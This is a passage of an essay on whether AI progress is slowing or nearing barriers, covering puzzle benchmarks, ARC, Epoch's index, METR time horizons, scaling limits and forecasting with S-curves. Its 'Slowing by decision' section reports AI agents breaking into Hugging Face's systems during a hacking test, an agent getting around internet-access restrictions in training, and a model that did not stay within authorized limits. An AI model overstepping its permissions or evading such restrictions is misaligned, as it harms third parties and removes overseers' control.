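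Lawsen (2025) argued in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the experiments were flawed. (Lawsen credits the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing.) The river puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, yet the study counted these cases as failures. Models also sometimes ended a long list of moves early with a note that the pattern continues. Lawsen instead asked several models for a short program that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs, and most of the programs were correct, though the trial was small. This result is weak evidence of reasoning, because the program is a textbook exercise that the models had probably seen many times.

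Limits on output length can't explain the collapse either. At ten tokens a move, the limit of 64,000 tokens is enough to solve the puzzle with twelve discs, and a solution for eight discs takes only about 2,550. Lawsen acknowledged that the collapse came well before the limit and suggested that models stop too soon because they misjudge how much they can write. But Apple's team found that with eight discs, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255. The team's revised paper omitted the impossible river puzzles and the towers of more than twelve discs but kept the same conclusion. Models already failed on the river puzzle with three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

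The figure of 40 moves is also evidence against the simplest explanation by accumulated errors, in which the error rate per move is constant. A solver that makes a mistake about once in 40 moves would finish the 31 moves of the five-disc puzzle less than half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved that puzzle almost every time, so its moves must have become less reliable as the number of discs grew. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) avoids this complication by always using ten discs and requesting only the first c moves. Accuracy still collapsed as c increased, closely following a formula in which small random errors accumulate. Length alone can therefore cause a collapse, and extra discs seem to make it happen sooner.

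An independent replication supported one side on the Tower of Hanoi and the other on the river puzzle. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, so that no answer had to be long. It still began to fail at around eight discs. On solvable versions of the river puzzle, it reliably took 100 pairs across with a boat for four, a task that can require 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. Five is the largest number of pairs that such a boat can get across. As with random formulas, the hardest river puzzles were close to the boundary between solvable and unsolvable, and size mattered much less.

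Engineers have since got past the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi without improving the model. The system in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) completed a task of more than a million moves, about as many as twenty discs require, without a mistake. It asks for each move separately, discards suspicious answers, and keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead of the others. If each vote is right with probability p and all the wrong votes agree, the wrong answer wins with probability

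1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^k)

If each vote has a 99 percent chance of being right and a move needs a lead of four votes, the chance of selecting a wrong move is about one in 96 million. A million moves in a row would then all be right about 99 percent of the time, provided the errors are independent. The collapse was therefore a barrier specific to producing the whole solution in one attempt. But voting on each move works only for tasks that someone already knows how to divide into small steps with definite answers.

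Newer models still show abrupt drops when they work alone. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro on nine kinds of puzzle and reports a sharp collapse. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5 solved all five examples of several puzzles at one difficulty level and none at the next. Five examples are too few to show how sharp the drop is, because true success rates of 90 and 10 percent would produce the same result about a third of the time. The levels also don't always match what is difficult for the model. On a puzzle called Solo, GPT-5 solved none of the easy examples and all of the normal ones.

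### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Researchers have also looked for jumps by keeping the task fixed and making the model larger. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. They wrote that such abilities cannot be predicted by extrapolating from the performance of smaller models.

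A year later, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that these jumps were an artifact of how researchers score models. If a model has to get all ten digits of an answer right, raising its accuracy per digit from 50 to 70, 90 and 99 percent raises the share of fully correct answers from 0.1 to 3, 35 and 90 percent. On a test that counts only perfect answers, the models seem to make almost no progress and then jump, even though the same models improve steadily when each correct digit earns credit.

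This explains only some of the jumps. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can solve only if it has a minimum number of layers, however the task is scored. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, concludes that smoother measures remove some jumps and leave others. For example, when researchers train the same model several times from different random starting points, some runs may acquire an ability while others don't. The average over many runs can then rise gradually with model size even though each run either has the ability or lacks it. METR's smooth curves similarly average over tasks that an agent nearly always passes or nearly always fails.

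### Barriers built on purpose

Chollet designed his ARC puzzles to expose what tests of learned skill miss, so ARC comes closest to a deliberate search for a difference in kind. Language models did poorly on the first version for five years. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5 percent, which Chollet called "a genuine breakthrough". *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked whether this showed that o3 was intelligent or that the test was a poor measure of intelligence.

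The second version seemed to restore the gap. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that in May 2025 the public o3 model scored 53.0 percent on the old puzzles and 3.0 percent on the new ones. The designers generally treated any score below 5 percent as noise. They had kept only new puzzles that at least two people had solved. But by March 2026, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6 percent, and in September OpenAI reported its own score of 95.0 percent.

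The apparent gap therefore closed in less than a year and a half, though closing it was expensive. In a competition that limits computing power, one of the leading entries scored 24 percent on the second version. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* concludes that the gains reflect spending on computation as much as new ideas. It also warns that the companies don't disclose their training data, so they may have trained their models on huge numbers of artificial puzzles of the same type.

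The third version replaced static puzzles with small interactive worlds. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the designers wanted it to require exploration, planning, memory and working out the goal. High scores on the earlier versions did not carry over to this one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 93.0 percent on the first version and 68.8 percent on the second, but it scored only 0.5 percent on the third, the best result of any leading model at the March 2026 release.

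A score near zero at release is weak evidence of a jump in difficulty, however, because the designers look for tasks that current systems fail. Tasks chosen from just beyond those systems' reach would produce the same low score even if difficulty rose smoothly. The scoring also magnifies differences in efficiency. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) scores each completed level by dividing the number of actions a human needs by the number the system used, then squaring the result. A system that finished every level would score 0.5 percent if it used 14 times as many actions as people, and 62.7 percent if it used 1.26 times as many.

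Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2 percent by July 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on September 3, according to the ARC Prize Foundation. This rise in under six months shows that systems built around language models can acquire the abilities the test requires, at least in worlds of this type. It doesn't show how they would do on a fourth version of the test, or whether they would have improved as fast on a test that no company was trying to pass.

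Software outside the models was part of what held the systems back. The 62.7 percent score came from the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes information between a model and the test. On the same day, the foundation also ran GPT-6 Astra with a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in its context during a long session, and the model scored 99.9 percent.

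## Whether today's progress is slowing

Companies can master a single test like ARC within months, so researchers use two broader measures, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizons, to judge whether AI progress as a whole is slowing. Neither had shown a slowdown by the end of November 2026. But both consist mostly of tasks that a computer can check, and the gains on ordinary work have been smaller, especially for people who need high reliability.

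### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, or ECI, combines scores on many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single scale. Epoch can't just average the scores, because the tests differ in difficulty and not every model takes every test. It fits a formula of this kind instead:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and a is how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 percent. The fit finds the values that best match all the known scores at once.

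This corrects for the way raw scores flatten near the top of a test. Suppose a is 0.2 and three successive models are 10, 20 and 30 points above the test's difficulty. They score 88, 98.2 and 99.8 percent, so equal steps in capability look like a rapid slowdown. The formula can correct for this only if the scores are accurate. If 2 percent of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that gets everything right scores 98 percent, and the formula will never place it more than about 20 points above the test's difficulty. Epoch has to keep adding harder tests to avoid such false ceilings, and the trend then depends partly on which tests it adds.

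Epoch gave GPT-5 a score of 150 in August 2025. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 in September 2026, and another Epoch page gives it 167. The score therefore rose by 15 or 16 points a year, compared with a trend of about 14 or 15 since 2024. Before April 2024, the best score rose about half as fast. Progress also differs between fields. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

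### METR's time horizons

METR gives each model about 230 tasks, several times each, and records whether it passes. METR (2026) describes the curve it then fits, which amounts to

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success and t the time a skilled person needs for the task. The 50 percent time horizon is h, because p is one-half when t equals h. The exponent b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

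In January 2026, METR estimated that this horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic are about four months. Over a year, doubling every 89 days multiplies the horizon by 17, while doubling every four months multiplies it by 8. The January figure came from a new set of tasks on which METR (2026) had re-estimated only 14 of 33 earlier models, and a correction in March lowered some recent horizons by up to 20 percent. The UK institute also used the 80 percent horizon.

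The slower estimate agrees with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that each doubling of the 80 percent horizon corresponds to about five ECI points. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months.

METR's tasks have a ceiling too, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. Suppose a model passes 80 percent of eight-hour tasks, and there are hardly any longer ones. If its success rate falls to 50 percent on tasks five times as long, its horizon is 40 hours. If the rate falls to 50 percent only on tasks ten times as long, its horizon is 80 hours. METR has little data to decide between these estimates, so a small change in a few results could look like a leap or a stall. The ceiling can also hide a real stall, because the tasks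 can't reliably distinguish models that stopped improving at 20 hours from models that went on to 200.

Even below the ceiling, a constant doubling time need not mean steady progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and found that those of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's January table lists GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes in March 2023, Claude 3.7 Sonnet at an hour in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 at 5.3 hours that November. The leading models thus took almost two years to make the first gain, which was mostly easy, and nine months to make the second, which was harder. If Fithian is right, their progress sped up in 2025 by more than the horizons suggest.

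*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements. The new test suite has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that take judgment. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

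### Ordinary work and high reliability

Training probably explains much of this unevenness. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check whether an answer is right, as it can in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in those two fields. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test that models take without outside tools, although it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. In November, an Anthropic mathematician said he had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

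Results on ordinary office work are more modest. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, not even the two models in the title, which led Epoch's index at the time.

The best data on real work over time come from OpenAI, which estimates how often its AI agents complete the research tasks that its staff give them. In September 2026, Naam read its estimates for January to July as flat. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* extended the record to October, and success rates had clearly risen. The first two rows below are OpenAI's estimates. The last two come from fitting METR's curve to those estimates, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths in the two groups.

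| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

On this rough calculation, the 50 percent horizon doubled about every five months, nearly as fast as METR's, while the 80 percent horizon grew by less than a third in seven months. The 80 percent figures extrapolate far from only two data points for each month. But Naam's more careful estimate for OpenAI, which adjusts for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, is also about 16 minutes. He puts Google's at nine minutes. Progress in 2026 has therefore been rapid for a manager who can check the work and discard half of it, but small for one who needs four good results out of five.

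Naam points out that the 80 percent horizon people infer from benchmarks is 33 times as long as OpenAI's real horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of this gap comes from how METR measures horizons rather than from reliability. METR times people who are new to a task, and an experienced employee may finish the same work much faster. METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and a definite way to score the result.

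He also stresses that the horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly than popular forecasts predicted. That is evidence against the forecasts, but like Dreyfus, he is partly measuring progress by how far it fell short of other people's expectations. The record is also short, and OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave the models as the models improved. If the tasks got harder, the success rate would understate the gains.

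METR's data show that a lag in reliability can be temporary. In late 2025, the 80 percent horizon stayed at about half an hour while the 50 percent horizon jumped. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours but an 80 percent horizon of only 70 minutes. Its 50 percent horizon was thus about ten times as long as its 80 percent horizon, compared with four times for Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year earlier. Claude Mythos Preview then reached an 80 percent horizon of about four hours in the spring. Nobody can tell whether the gap narrowed, because METR knows only that the model's 50 percent horizon was at least 16 hours.

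### The pretraining wall

In late 2024, many people thought AI progress had reached a barrier. The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model improved less on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start his own company, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. At a conference that December, Sutskever said that the supply of data had peaked because there is only one internet. OpenAI released its new large model as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It was expensive to run, and reasoning models beat it in mathematics.

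Two years later, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released a chart that helps to judge these claims. It shows how well each generation of OpenAI's models predicted text after pretraining, measured by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, or roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little, though they appeared almost three years apart. Pretraining improved again starting with GPT-5.3, and by GPT-6.2 the gain was large.

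The people who reported a plateau in 2024 seem to have been right about OpenAI's pretraining, but AI progress as a whole did not stall. Epoch's index rose faster in those years than before, mainly because developers had turned to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. The plateau was at most a barrier to one method, and pretraining has since started improving again.

The flat stretch may not have been a barrier even for pretraining. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-4.5 was an exception and was also a larger model, and scaling laws predict that larger models do better. OpenAI may have kept its other models small because large ones cost too much to run for hundreds of millions of users. The chart also has weaknesses. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which affects the loss per token, and it tested the models on a small amount of text. Ord suspects that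 the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement.

### What steady progress costs

Epoch's index can rise steadily even if each point takes more effort to gain. On the figures Ord used, effective compute, which also counts better algorithms, grows twelvefold a year, or 3.6 doublings. A rise of 14 index points a year is therefore about 4 points per doubling. If that number holds, every doubling brings the same gain, as it roughly did in chess. If companies have to double their effort faster and faster to keep gaining 14 points a year, returns are falling more severely than they would with a constant gain per doubling.

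Some inputs have been growing faster. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, which helps pay for their compute, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of eightfold a year in 2026. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives two of OpenAI's internal figures. The work AI agents do for each researcher rose elevenfold, from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days of work per day, while OpenAI's own version of Epoch's index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only about 17 percent faster than Epoch's trend of 14. So far, much more effort has produced only slightly faster progress, though the periods may not match and research takes months to show up in a finished model.

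Matching a level of AI performance that has already been reached gets cheaper very quickly. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that the price of a given level is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. The rising costs are for work at the frontier.

Money may be the first input whose growth slows. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77 percent more than the year before, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. At that rate, their annual investment would reach $4 trillion after three more years, or about an eighth of the American economy. Revenue can't grow eightfold a year for long either. After three years, $100 billion would become $51 trillion, more than 40 percent of what the world produces in a year.

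The physical limits seem further off. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch estimated the largest training run each bottleneck would allow by 2030.

| Bottleneck | Largest training run in 2030, in operations |
|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| Chip production | 9 × 10²⁹ |
| Data, including images and video | 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Delays in passing data between chips | 3 × 10³¹ |

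Power is the tightest of these limits, but it would still allow a training run 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's. At fourfold growth a year, developers would reach that size in late 2029. Each estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but at that rate of growth, such an error would shift the date by less than two years.

Text runs out sooner than data in general. Another Epoch estimate from 2024 puts the usable stock of public human writing at about 300 trillion tokens, and Meta's Llama 3 had already used 15 trillion that year. If compute grows fourfold each year and developers divide it between model size and training data as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, the amount of text used doubles every year, so a single model would use the entire stock in 2028. Developers can add images, video and text written by other models. Reinforcement learning needs problems with checkable answers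 more than it needs text, and computers can generate many such problems.

### AI's share of AI research

AI systems could offset some of the rising difficulty by doing more of the research. Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (September 2026) that Anthropic estimated Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. OpenAI staff still credit people with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

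In May 2026, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. But it criticized the company for overlooking that AI could speed up research considerably before automating it. METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data to see whether such a speedup was happening.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that AI progress at Anthropic had probably accelerated. On Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Its researchers estimated that AI use could account for about 80 percent of the acceleration, according to Marketplace's *What happens if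 AI becomes its own successor?* (2026). They had thought an acceleration this large was unlikely because of diminishing returns. They also saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but had little confidence in this because their view of the bottlenecks had changed several times.

Outsiders can't check much of this, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR warned that the index favors checkable tasks and that Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow, which would make normal growth look like a speedup. Naam thinks much of the visible acceleration came from Anthropic catching up with its competitors. He also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster-growing spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. The strongest evidence comes from unreleased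 models. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding the newest internal models raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump and no other change of pace.

OpenAI's staff also use agents heavily, but on a similar measure the company found only a small increase in its rate of progress, Mother Jones reports. Some of the difference may come from Anthropic's slower start.

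People's impressions of their own speed are a poor guide. In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and METR treated this as very weak evidence. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a smaller figure from an experiment in which people had eight hours to make a training program run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, so it worked 1.8 times as fast. The experiment was a pilot with a single task whose goal was easy to measure.

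Even a large speedup on such tasks may barely affect research as a whole. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that faster coding adds little if the rest of the work is the bottleneck. If coding takes half of a researcher's time, coding ten times as fast makes the whole job 1.8 times as fast, and instant coding would only double the speed. Experiments also need computing power, which faster coding doesn't provide. OpenAI's earlier post *Research acceleration* (2026) likewise cautioned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with its measures of coding and experiments.

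A faster pace also isn't necessarily self-sustaining. Suppose a model that is twice as good makes the next improvement 1.5 times as hard to find. If the model lets the same staff with the same computers do 1.3 times as much research, progress slows unless the company adds resources. At 1.8 times as much, progress speeds up without added resources, and the next model speeds it up again. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues judged that these feedback loops were "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration. METR's findings two months later are consistent with this, because Anthropic's people, chips and spending were all growing too. But the findings suggest that AI help now outweighs the rising difficulty at Anthropic, at least for tasks with checkable answers.

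### Slowing by decision

Progress can also slow because people choose to slow it. During a test of their hacking skills in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that OpenAI then paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. Anthropic paused riskier parts of its training for several weeks.

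In September, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. The company stopped that run and announced a wider pause for its most capable models. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026).

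None of these decisions has clearly affected the trend. At 14 index points a year, a two-week halt to all progress reduces the gain by about half a point, less than the difference between Epoch's own two scores for GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI had released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, by late November. A six-month halt at every leading company would reduce the gain by seven points and look much like a barrier on a chart.

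Internal data could help distinguish a deliberate slowdown from a barrier. When a company holds back a finished model, its public results level off while its internal results keep rising. When it stops training, both level off, but so does its effort, and progress should resume when training does. At a barrier, effort continues but results don't improve. Outsiders rarely see internal data, which is one reason Pachocki's chart is useful. He published it partly so that companies could compare their progress and agree on common limits. If they agree on limits, a flat curve may show only that they are following them.

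Technical difficulty can also lead a company to decide to stop. OpenAI knew how to make GPT-6.1 Astra more capable than earlier models, but not how to keep it reliably within its limits. If models get harder to control as they improve, companies that insist on control will have to stop more often or for longer, even if making models more capable gets no harder.

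## Whether a limit or a barrier can be seen in advance

AI progress had not slowed by November 2026, but it could still be near its end, because a curve that is about to level off can look almost the same as one that will keep rising for years.

An S-curve starts with exponential growth, bends, and levels off at a ceiling. The usual formula for a curve that starts at 1 and has a ceiling of K is

x = KE / (K − 1 + E)

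where E is the level that pure exponential growth would have reached by then. The table compares two such curves with growth that stays exponential until it meets a barrier.

| Pure exponential growth | S-curve, ceiling 100 | S-curve, ceiling 1,000 | Barrier at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 20 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 50 | 34 | 48 | 50 |
| 100 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
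| 1,000 | 91 | 500 | 100 |

The two S-curves differ by less than 4 percent at the point where exponential growth would have reached 5, even though one ceiling is ten times the other. By the time exponential growth would have reached 100, the curves are at 50 and 91. The difference is then obvious, but the curve with the lower ceiling is already halfway to it.

An S-curve that has reached 10 percent of its ceiling is generally about 10 percent below the exponential curve it first followed. If the quantity doubles every four months, it is only 18 days behind the exponential by then, and it will be halfway to its ceiling in about 13 months. Few measurements of AI are precise enough to reveal such a short delay. METR's March 2026 correction alone lowered some recent time-horizon estimates by up to 20 percent.

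The barrier in the last column doesn't bend the curve before progress reaches it. Progress can slow before a real barrier, as Bar-Hillel expected in translation, but the curve then looks like one approaching a gradual limit. The shape of past progress therefore gives only weak warning of a gradual limit and none of an abrupt barrier.

### Fitting a ceiling to real data

Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) found in *Sigmoids behaving badly* that S-curves often fit past data well but predict poorly unless the data run from before the bend to after it. Early data show how fast something is growing but little about what will slow it down. The fits also tend to place the bend close to the present. The paper discusses failed forecasts of peak oil and COVID-19 cases. Some S-curves give even less warning than the ones in the table, because they are purely exponential until they reach half their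 ceiling.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models. Growth on this curve starts to slow on June 6, 2025, eight months before the paper appeared. In mid-2025, METR measured horizons of up to about two hours for the best models. An S-curve of this type starts to slow at half its ceiling, so this one levels off at around three or four hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released the same month as the paper, had a horizon of about 12 hours, though on a newer set of tasks.

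Part of the trouble was that Ge and colleagues minimized squared errors in the horizons themselves instead of their logarithms. The same percentage error then counts 10,000 times as much for a horizon 100 times as long, so the last few models largely determined the curve. They did say that they were not offering a rigorous forecast, and they considered continued exponential growth plausible. Their aim was to show how fragile such forecasts are. (The title of the conference version, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, is less cautious.)

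The data are ambiguous even with a better method. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis posted online, fitted four kinds of growth: steady exponential growth, two accelerating forms, and growth toward a ceiling. All four matched the past about equally well. The three without a ceiling predict that AI will reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks between late 2027 and late 2028, while the fourth almost never reaches that rate. A commenter from METR objected that data going back to 2019 would probably favor some shapes over others, but adding the older AI models barely changed the comparison.

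When a progress curve bends also depends on whether it measures the difficulty of tasks or their length in minutes, since Fithian found that longer tasks aren't always much harder for AI.

People who expect a plateau often expect it too soon. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* puts Ge and colleagues' curve at the top of a list of such mistakes. Official forecasters repeatedly expected solar power's growth to level off, and UN forecasters repeatedly expected falling birth rates to steady, but both trends continued. But these cases were chosen because the forecasts failed, so they don't show how often such forecasts are wrong.

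For someone who knows nothing about what drives a trend, the essay recommends Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long again as it already has. In its simplest form, the chance that a trend t years old ends within the next s years is

s / (t + s)

If the current trend began in 2019, it is seven years old, and the rule gives it a 22 percent chance of ending within two years. But the start date is debatable. Counting from the first reasoning model in September 2024 gives 50 percent, and counting from AlexNet in 2012 gives about 12 percent. The rule also assumes that the forecaster encounters the trend at a random moment, but people are more likely to ask when a trend will end if it seems to be faltering.

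### New methods on top of old ones

A trend can outlast every method that contributes to it. Suppose developers introduce a new method every two years, each with a ceiling ten times as high as the last, and overall ability is the sum of their contributions. Each contribution at first grows tenfold a year, and it reaches half its ceiling two years after its predecessor did. The total then grows by factors of about 2.8 and 3.5 in alternate years, which is nearly a straight line on a logarithmic chart, even though every method levels off.

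Suppose that one of these methods has no successor. When that method reaches half its ceiling, the total is only 15 percent lower than it would have been with successors. A year later, the total is 50 percent lower and has less than 10 percent left to grow. Someone who watched only the total would have very little time to notice the change.

Ge and colleagues multiply the curves instead of adding them, because they think training in reasoning greatly improves a model only if the model is already strong. They prove that a product of staggered S-curves grows exponentially at first and levels off after the last one bends. In between, growth slows each time a curve bends. With five equal curves, each bend cuts the growth rate by a fifth of its original value. A steady trend therefore requires new curves to start as old ones bend.

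In a model of this kind fitted to METR's data, the curve for basic ability bent in November 2024 and the curve for reasoning on June 6, 2026. The second date has also passed without a visible slowdown.

The airspeed record went through several such curves as jets replaced propellers. According to AI Impacts, it rose by about 16 miles per hour a year until 1956, when a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, broke it by a wide margin, and by about 129 miles per hour a year from then until 1976. It then stopped rising, at about 2,200 miles per hour. Astral Codex Ten attributes this to a lack of economic and political will to build anything faster. In Papert's terms, an Economic Barrier prevented another curve from following the last one, and nobody could have predicted that barrier from a chart of speeds.

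Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, suggest testing how much a trend depends on luck by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the trend would still have held. Moore's law does well on this test because it has survived several changes of technology.

AI progress since 2024 does less well. If nobody had trained models to reason until 2026, the flat stretch in OpenAI's pretraining might have shown up in the overall trend. But the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, only four months after OpenAI's first. A competitor might have found the method before long if OpenAI had not, although DeepSeek had OpenAI's example to follow.

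### Other warning signs

Three other signs might indicate a barrier when the curve doesn't: a theory of what the method can't represent, failures that persist as effort grows, and tasks on which the success rate is zero, not just low. We can check each sign against what happened in the 1960s.

Theory is the clearest way to see a limit or barrier in advance, but it applies only to the exact method analyzed. The first mechanical dictionaries translated each word separately, so they would translate "pen" the same way in every sentence. Anyone could have worked out in 1954 that such a dictionary would sometimes be wrong, however fast the computer. The 1969 proof about single-layer perceptrons was equally sound, and people went wrong only when they extended it to networks with more layers. In chess, the combinatorial explosion meant that no program could search to the end of the game, but this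 didn't show how well a program could play with a shallower search.

To find out whether a failure persists, researchers have to increase the effort and see what happens. Ken Thompson did this in his chess experiments with Belle in the 1970s, and the extra computing helped. Dreyfus thought that chess had failed this test, and he quoted Newell, Shaw and Simon's remark that three early programs played about equally well "with roughly the same amount of computing time". But comparing programs at the same computing time doesn't show what more of it would achieve.

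Translation was a fairer test, because work on it grew enormously in the 1950s and programs still could not reliably choose the right word. The warning was correct in this case, because dictionaries and hand-written rules never solved the problem for ordinary text.

Zero success is weak evidence of a barrier after only a few attempts. According to Dreyfus, Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program lost all of its "five or six" games. A program with a 39 percent chance of winning each game would win none of six games about one time in twenty. Even after 100 failures in a row, the true success rate could be as high as 3 percent. Errors can also accumulate over a long task until the chance of success is practically zero, as they do on the Tower of Hanoi.

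Consistent failure on a short task is stronger evidence of a barrier than failure on a long one, because errors have little room to accumulate. "The box was in the pen" has six words, yet programs in 1960 had no reliable way to interpret it, and a faster computer would not have helped. In pattern recognition, Uhr and Vossler's program had limited success at finding its own features, and that success was a better guide to the future than the failures of the time.

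These signs could show which methods would fail, but not how long it would take to find better ones. Armstrong and colleagues explain why by distinguishing grind from insight. Grind means applying work and resources to a problem that people already know how to solve, and managers can often estimate how long it will take. Insight requires an unexpected idea, which nobody can schedule. This distinction is close to Papert's between Economic and Theory Barriers, and it implies that forecasters can predict when an Economic Barrier will be overcome much more easily than when a Theory Barrier will.

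### The forecasters of 1957 to 1965

Simon made four predictions in his 1957 talk, all with a deadline of ten years.

| Prediction for 1967 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997, 30 years late |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | 29 years late if the Robbins conjecture counts as important, and later if not |
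| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | Not by 1967; in the 1990s, David Cope's program imitated Bach well enough to fool some listeners, but critics disagreed about its worth |
| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs or statements about them | Computer models became common, but most theories did not take this form |

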